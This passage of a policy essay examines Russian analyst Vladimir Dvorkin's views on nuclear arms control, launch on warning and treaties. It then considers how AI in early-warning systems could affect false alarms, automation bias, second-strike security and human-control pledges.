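Dvorkin treated unmanned systems differently, mainly as a question of treaty law. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and Russia complained that American Predator and Reaper drones violated it. In 2018 Dvorkin wrote that the treaty's definition of a cruise missile could apply to drones, although its drafters had not had them in mind. But in March 2019 he wrote in the Russian-German newspaper Peterburgsky Dialog that the definition did not fully fit, because a cruise missile is not meant to return to its launch site. Both times he recommended a separate agreement on drones, since many countries were developing them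 quickly. He did not discuss how much autonomy such aircraft might have.

### His record on artificial intelligence

Dvorkin does not mention artificial intelligence in his 2015 essay, his 2016 article on hypersonic weapons, his 2018 chapter or his Carnegie paper of February 2019. Nor does he mention it in the abstract of the December 2019 article or in his opening statement to a Luxembourg Forum conference in June 2022. He may have addressed the subject in his other publications, which include a 2020 article on scenarios of nuclear deterrence.

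In the chapter after Dvorkin's in the 2018 volume, Roberts calls the effect of AI on a disarming strike unknown but potentially troubling, because AI could make concealment, deception and mobility less useful and could speed up decisions. Dvorkin's claim that most of Russia's mobile missiles would survive depends on mobility. He did not discuss AI's possible effect on mobility in the Carnegie paper a few months later.

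According to a Luxembourg Forum press release (2021), participants in a conference that Dvorkin chaired in May 2021 wanted the next arms treaty to cover all new types of nuclear weapons, "such as autonomous systems and hypersonic weapons". "Autonomous" here probably refers to uncrewed delivery systems, such as the long-range nuclear torpedo that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018, rather than to software that makes decisions. The press release does not attribute the phrase to Dvorkin.

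In June 2022, four months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Dvorkin asked the nuclear powers to declare that their arsenals exist only to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, respond to one. His statement appears in the Luxembourg Forum's *Preventing the Possibility of Nuclear Weapon Use in Combat Actions in Ukraine* (2022). He worried that the American phrase "extreme circumstances" could be read to allow a nuclear response to massive cyberattacks. He also asked that leaders have more time to decide, to guard against errors by early-warning systems and "misinterpretation of the information received from these systems and from other sources". He said they could take this time without losing control of their forces because they have backup channels for giving orders.

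Finally, he asked for political, organisational and technical measures that would make it impossible for one person to decide to use nuclear weapons. He said existing procedures do not rule this out. He wanted the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to adopt all three principles first, followed by India, Pakistan and Israel.

Dvorkin is concerned with errors in the warning and in how people read it, whatever the cause, so this argument also covers a mistake by an AI system, although he does not draw that inference himself. His rule against decisions by one person would not prevent several people from relying on the same faulty software.

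Some of Dvorkin's colleagues at IMEMO have made new technology their main subject. Karasev (2020), in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability*, writes that many experts see a need to work out how the latest information technologies fit into the theory of nuclear stability. Dmitry Stefanovich (2025), who works in the same IMEMO centre as Dvorkin, starts *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* from two recent changes, rapid technological progress and worsening international relations. His title presents new technologies as a source of instability, while Dvorkin had mostly told Russian officials not to exaggerate them. They may differ partly in emphasis, since Dvorkin also thought that some new technologies could have serious consequences and wanted governments to discuss them.

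Russian officials have spoken about AI more directly. At a Moscow conference, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov was asked whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of AI competition. According to Reuters, he said it could, citing work on nuclear deterrence that would protect Russia for decades. Like Dvorkin's reassurance about missile defence, his answer concerns deliberate attacks, not false alarms.

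### Talks, warhead limits and the end of New START

In the Carnegie paper, Dvorkin responded to new technologies by calling for open, regular talks between the two governments on strategic stability, with briefings for legislators in both countries. The talks would cover conventional, cyber, space, anti-satellite and other offensive weapons. In 2016 he had also proposed that Russia, the United States and China consult on hypersonic weapons.

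He wanted Russia and the United States to extend New START for five years and then negotiate deeper cuts, to 1,000–1,200 warheads and 500–550 delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers) each. New START allowed 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles, so his limits would have been about 20–35% lower. The lower end is close to what President Barack Obama had proposed and Moscow had refused. Dvorkin thought Moscow's stated reasons for refusing, including missile defence and the threat of a non-nuclear strike, were not well founded.

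He also tried to save the INF Treaty. In *Peterburgsky Dialog* he suggested that the United States visibly alter its launchers in Romania and Poland so that they could not fire Tomahawks. Russia would dismantle the 9M729, the cruise missile that Washington said violated the treaty. Inspectors would check both steps. If Romania or Poland refused to admit Russian inspectors, the Americans could demonstrate the change on an identical launcher at home. The treaty ended that August.

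New START lasted longer. The two countries extended it in 2021, as Dvorkin had recommended, and at a summit in Geneva that June they agreed to hold a dialogue on strategic stability, which led to two working groups. A year later, at the Luxembourg Forum conference on Ukraine, the American political scientist Robert Legvold called for the dialogue to resume. In 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2024), and the two sides never negotiated the further cuts.

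The treaty expired in February 2026. In *Chapter 2. Nuclear Weapons*, the PIR Center had described it as the only treaty still limiting the great powers' nuclear arsenals. The centre thought it was unclear whether anything would replace the treaty, although Russia had taken some steps toward possible talks.

Dvorkin had warned about the consequences of losing the treaty. It provided for up to eighteen inspections a year on each side and dozens of kinds of notification. He doubted that satellites could replace these measures, because satellites cannot easily show how many warheads a missile carries. By his figures, an American Trident II missile usually carried four or five warheads but could hold perhaps twelve, and a Minuteman III carried one but could hold three. Loading them fully would more than double the American strategic arsenal. He expected that countries without reliable information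 would overestimate each other, build more weapons, and find it harder to disprove the exaggerated fears he had spent years arguing against.

He thought that negotiations could restrain weapons programmes even before they produced a treaty. In a chapter for the Luxembourg Forum's *Arms Control*, published after the INF Treaty had begun to collapse, he recalled that the Soviet Union stopped deploying its Kuryer and Skorost mobile missiles during earlier talks, and that the United States did the same with its Midgetman. Neither government wanted to pay for weapons that it might soon have to destroy. He therefore supported three-way talks with China on intermediate-range missiles, although he thought a treaty that all three could verify was hardly feasible.

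The end of the Cold War and the Soviet Union's shortage of money may explain the cancellations better than the talks do, which makes the examples less convincing. Dvorkin acknowledges that some experts doubt negotiations would delay new missiles, and that his precedents all come from talks between two countries. Those precedents also involve large missiles that inspectors can count, whereas a government could agree to limit a cyber weapon and keep a copy that no inspector would find.

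## How artificial intelligence in early warning bears on his argument

Dvorkin's case against launch on warning does not depend on what kind of computer processes the data, so it should also hold for a warning system that uses AI. He does not draw that inference in the essays where he makes the case.

Other people have taken up the separate question of whether AI would make the danger larger or smaller. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. People on both sides therefore rely on reasoning about mechanisms and on experience with older kinds of automation.

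### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

An AI model can recognise patterns faster than a person and take in more data. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, that AI in early-warning systems could therefore give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Horowitz makes the same point and adds that people with more time are more likely to deliberate than to act on a snap judgment.

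AI would probably give Russian leaders little extra time to decide, because most of the delay comes from the radars' horizon, which software cannot change. If AI removed the minute or two that the radars need to establish a track, leaders would have roughly fourteen or fifteen minutes to decide about an ICBM instead of thirteen, and four or five minutes for a submarine-launched missile instead of three. AI might save more time by interpreting the satellite data sooner, but a leader who acted on those data alone would lose the check that the radars provide.

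Faster warnings can also be less accurate, because a system that reports earlier has usually collected less data. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), a mathematical study of warning that uses the attack on Pearl Harbor as its example, treats the timing of a warning as a balance between false alerts and missed ones, given how much lead time the response needs.

Other writers expect AI to leave leaders with less time. Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* lists shorter decision times among the ways military AI could weaken deterrence. According to Horowitz, if AI speeds up conventional war, a government may fear losing before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It would then have more reason to adopt launch on warning or to give commanders launch authority in advance.

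These predictions are compatible because they mostly concern different systems. AI in a country's own warning network may give its leaders an extra minute to decide, while AI in the enemy's forces may take away several. The extra minute helps only if military planners do not shorten the decision procedure to match. Dvorkin's remedy would give leaders much more time, since a country that waits for the attack to land does not have to decide before the missiles arrive.

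### How much an alarm proves

A calculation shows why a very reliable system can still mislead. The numbers are illustrative and not Dvorkin's. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and the warning system detects 99.9 percent of attacks and gives one false alarm per 100,000 days, or about one every 274 years.

Over ten million days, this system would report about ten real attacks and a hundred false ones, so only about 10 of 110 alarms, or 9 percent, would be real. The share is this low because false alarms, though extremely rare, are still more common than attacks. In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives the chance of an attack after the alarm as *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

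Adding a second, equally reliable sensor can change the result completely, but how much it changes depends on whether the two sensors make the same mistakes.

| Evidence | Chance of attack before | Chance of attack after |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9% |
| Two alarms from independent sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% |
| Two alarms, where the second sensor repeats 1% of the first's false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |
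| Two alarms, where the second sensor repeats half of the first's false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 17% |
| One alarm in a crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |

Satellites and radars are fairly close to independent because they measure different things. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and a radar detects radio waves that bounce off the warheads. Sunlight can cause a false detection on a satellite, but it produces no radar echo. This independence revealed that the American alarm of 1979 was false.

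If one AI model processes both streams of data and gives a single assessment, part of this protection disappears. A flaw in the model's training, or a successful cyberattack on it, could make the satellites and the radars appear to agree. Leaders might think the evidence justified the 99.99 percent figure when it justified only 17 percent. Two separate models would be safer, but they might still share some errors if engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks. The public does not know how far any country has gone toward combining the data this way.

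The other country's own data would be the most independent check. Podvig discusses a proposed American–Russian centre where each side could see the other's warning information. He thinks it would probably have helped identify the Norwegian research rocket in 1995, but he doubts its value in a serious crisis, when each side would have reasons to distrust the other's data.

The last row of the table bears most directly on Dvorkin's worry about crises. The sensors are no better, but the same alarm now seems almost conclusive because an attack was already thought more likely. That conclusion is sound if the one-in-a-thousand estimate is right. If fear has raised the estimate and the true chance is still one in a million, a leader will be 99 percent sure of an attack when the correct figure is 9 percent.

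Soviet practice may have followed a similar logic. Podvig writes that the Soviet military would have made launch on warning its main response only when it had additional information, as in a serious crisis. Some of that information could have been little more than the knowledge that tensions were high.

Crises also produce false alarms. At the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert spread to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake. An officer recognised the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. The *Introduction* to the set of essays that includes Horowitz's article retells the story from the political scientist Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*.

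The false-alarm rate in the example is low by historical standards, since false alarms reached the Soviet General Staff fairly regularly. With one false alarm a year, a single alarm would mean only a 0.04 percent chance of attack in normal times and about 27 percent in the crisis. Anyone who wants a more convincing warning system therefore has good reason to reduce its errors.

### Filtering out errors, and trusting the filter

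The best case for AI in early warning is that it could reduce false alarms. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that more advanced automation could do this by helping operators identify real threats and false cues in a growing mass of data. A model could compare a suspicious signal with thousands of earlier reflections, satellite faults and rocket launches, without getting tired or frightened. In the example above, a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise the chance that a peacetime alarm was real from 9 to 50 percent.

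It is hard to know whether errors have become that rare. To be 95 percent confident that a system gives no more than one false alarm per 100,000 days, engineers would have to watch it for about 820 years without seeing one. They can test it much faster in simulations, but only against situations they have thought of. Missile tests and space launches provide real examples of single rockets, but there has never been a mass nuclear attack. Horowitz points out that developers would have to use simulated data. Messmer adds that there is little data from nuclear crises, so a model trained on other kinds of crisis might misread the signals.

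Messmer also distinguishes rule-based AI from neural networks. A rule-based system gives the same answer each time and follows steps that a specialist can trace. A neural network learns patterns from data, and even its designers may be unable to explain a particular answer. This makes its wrong answers harder to challenge when an operator has only a few minutes. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Petrov's crew found no fault when they checked their equipment and software in 1983, even though that software was simpler.

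With AI, people may also stop looking for mistakes. Podvig argued that operators are less likely to question a system they trust, which he thought could make a serious malfunction more dangerous in the better American early-warning system than in the Soviet one. He was not writing about AI, but his point applies to it too.

Automation bias could undo most of a technical improvement. If an old system produces one false alarm per 100,000 days and operators catch nine out of ten, leaders receive one per million days. If a new AI system produces a tenth as many, but operators trust it so much that they catch only one in ten, leaders receive one per 1.1 million days, only about 10 percent fewer than before.

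The catch rates are invented, but experiments have found the same tendency. Horowitz cites work by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people monitored a task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse. They missed events it had not flagged, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A military example is from 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft although people were supervising them.

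Horowitz expects this problem to change with time. In his model, people first trust a new technology too much. After accidents and disappointments they trust it too little, even as it improves, and with experience their trust comes to match its performance. He thinks training can speed this up. His research with Lauren Kahn found that people who knew only a little about AI were the most prone to overconfidence. He also suggests that slightly too little trust might be useful for detecting missile attacks, which is close to Podvig's view of the distrustful Soviet operators.

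The model may be too optimistic for early warning. People learn how far to trust a map application because they use it every day and notice when it is wrong, but an operator may serve a whole career without seeing the warning system report a large attack, real or false. Exercises can supply some of the missing experience if they include errors that the operators have to find.

### Whether a secure second strike limits the danger

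Horowitz argues that countries' use of AI in nuclear systems will depend above all on how confident they are in their second-strike capability. A government that is sure it can retaliate has little need for a fast but unreliable technology, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may accept the risk. He suggests that such confidence may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions, while North Korea or Pakistan might find automation more tempting. He connects Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers to its feeling that its conventional forces are inferior.

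This fits well with Dvorkin's argument. If he is right that most of Russia's mobile missiles would survive, Moscow needs neither launch on warning nor risky automation to deter an attack. But the Russian government has to believe this, and Dvorkin spent years complaining that Russian officials exaggerated the threats to their forces.

Governments may also have other reasons to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether an automated launch system makes a nuclear threat more believable. They asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, and randomly varied Russia's threat against NATO. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones, and they found some inconsistent evidence that automation made explicit threats even more credible or effective. A leader who wanted to win a confrontation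 might therefore automate part of the launch process even with a secure arsenal. Horowitz also mentions that authoritarian leaders may want to automate because they trust machines more than their own soldiers.

A more serious objection is that AI could itself reduce confidence in a second strike, because Dvorkin's claim about survival depends on an attacker not knowing where the mobile launchers are. An attacker who knew a group of launchers' location when the attack began would not have to cover the group's whole deployment area. Even if the group could drive 20 kilometres in any direction, a few dozen warheads might be enough, instead of about 2,000.

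Horowitz explains how AI might supply that knowledge. Drones could watch the launchers for long periods, and algorithms could combine the drones' pictures with other intelligence quickly enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. He has doubts, though, because the attacker would have to track launchers all over a large country at once, send their positions to the weapons and hit the launchers before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. He is also sceptical about finding missile submarines, because underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and watching even the known chokepoints would take a very large number of sensors.

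The attacker would also have to find nearly all of the launchers, since even a small surviving fraction could do enormous damage. Tracking therefore seems unlikely to make a disarming strike safe for the attacker soon, and Dvorkin's conclusion on this point still holds.

Fear of such a strike could still change Russian policy. The *Introduction* names launch on warning as one way a country might respond if its nuclear forces became newly vulnerable. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) lists five ways to protect a second strike: building more weapons than an enemy can destroy, hiding them, moving them, hardening their shelters, and loosening central control over launches. If hiding and moving work less well, a government will rely more on the other three. A Russian general who believed that AI had made mobile launchers as vulnerable as the old Soviet silos could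 use Dvorkin's reasoning about those silos to argue against him.

### Pledges of human control

Governments have mostly responded to AI by promising that people will stay in charge of nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) reported in June 2025 that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they intend to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use. Horowitz gives France, Britain, the United States and China as examples. Russia is not on his list, which he does not present as complete.

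US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it the first such statement by the two countries. It did not arise from a fear that either country was about to hand over control to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

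The agreement of November 2026 is broader but vaguer. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His remarks, in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), do not mention nuclear weapons. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

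"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since a person who approves a machine's recommendation without examining it is still involved. SIPRI has suggested that future talks define how much human control is necessary and set limits on AI in nuclear systems. Such talks may be difficult. Both the United States and China declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at an international summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

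The pledges still have some value because they rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Schwartz and Horowitz note that some scholars have called for such a system, an American version of Perimeter. Horowitz thinks a wider agreement on human control could make it less likely that an algorithm's error leads to nuclear war, but he acknowledges that the countries least sure of their second strike may be the least willing to sign.

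In the accident Dvorkin describes, a president sees a false report of a massive attack, believes it and orders a launch. Every pledge to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control, including the American–Chinese statement of 2024, permits this because a person makes the decision. If the report came from AI, the president may have no other source to compare it with and no time to ask how the system produced it.

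A pledge would help more if it also covered the information that leaders receive. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review comes closest to this, because it promises to keep a person in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". Sethi recommends using AI only to support decisions and keeping early-warning systems physically separate from launch commands. The separation would stop a false alarm from launching missiles automatically, but the president could still order a launch in response to one.

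Human control would protect against the kind of accident Dvorkin describes only if the people in charge had time to check the warning and could check it against data that the same AI model had not processed. Renouncing launch on warning would give them that time, provided they kept to it in a crisis. None of these pledges of human control requires a government to renounce launch on warning.
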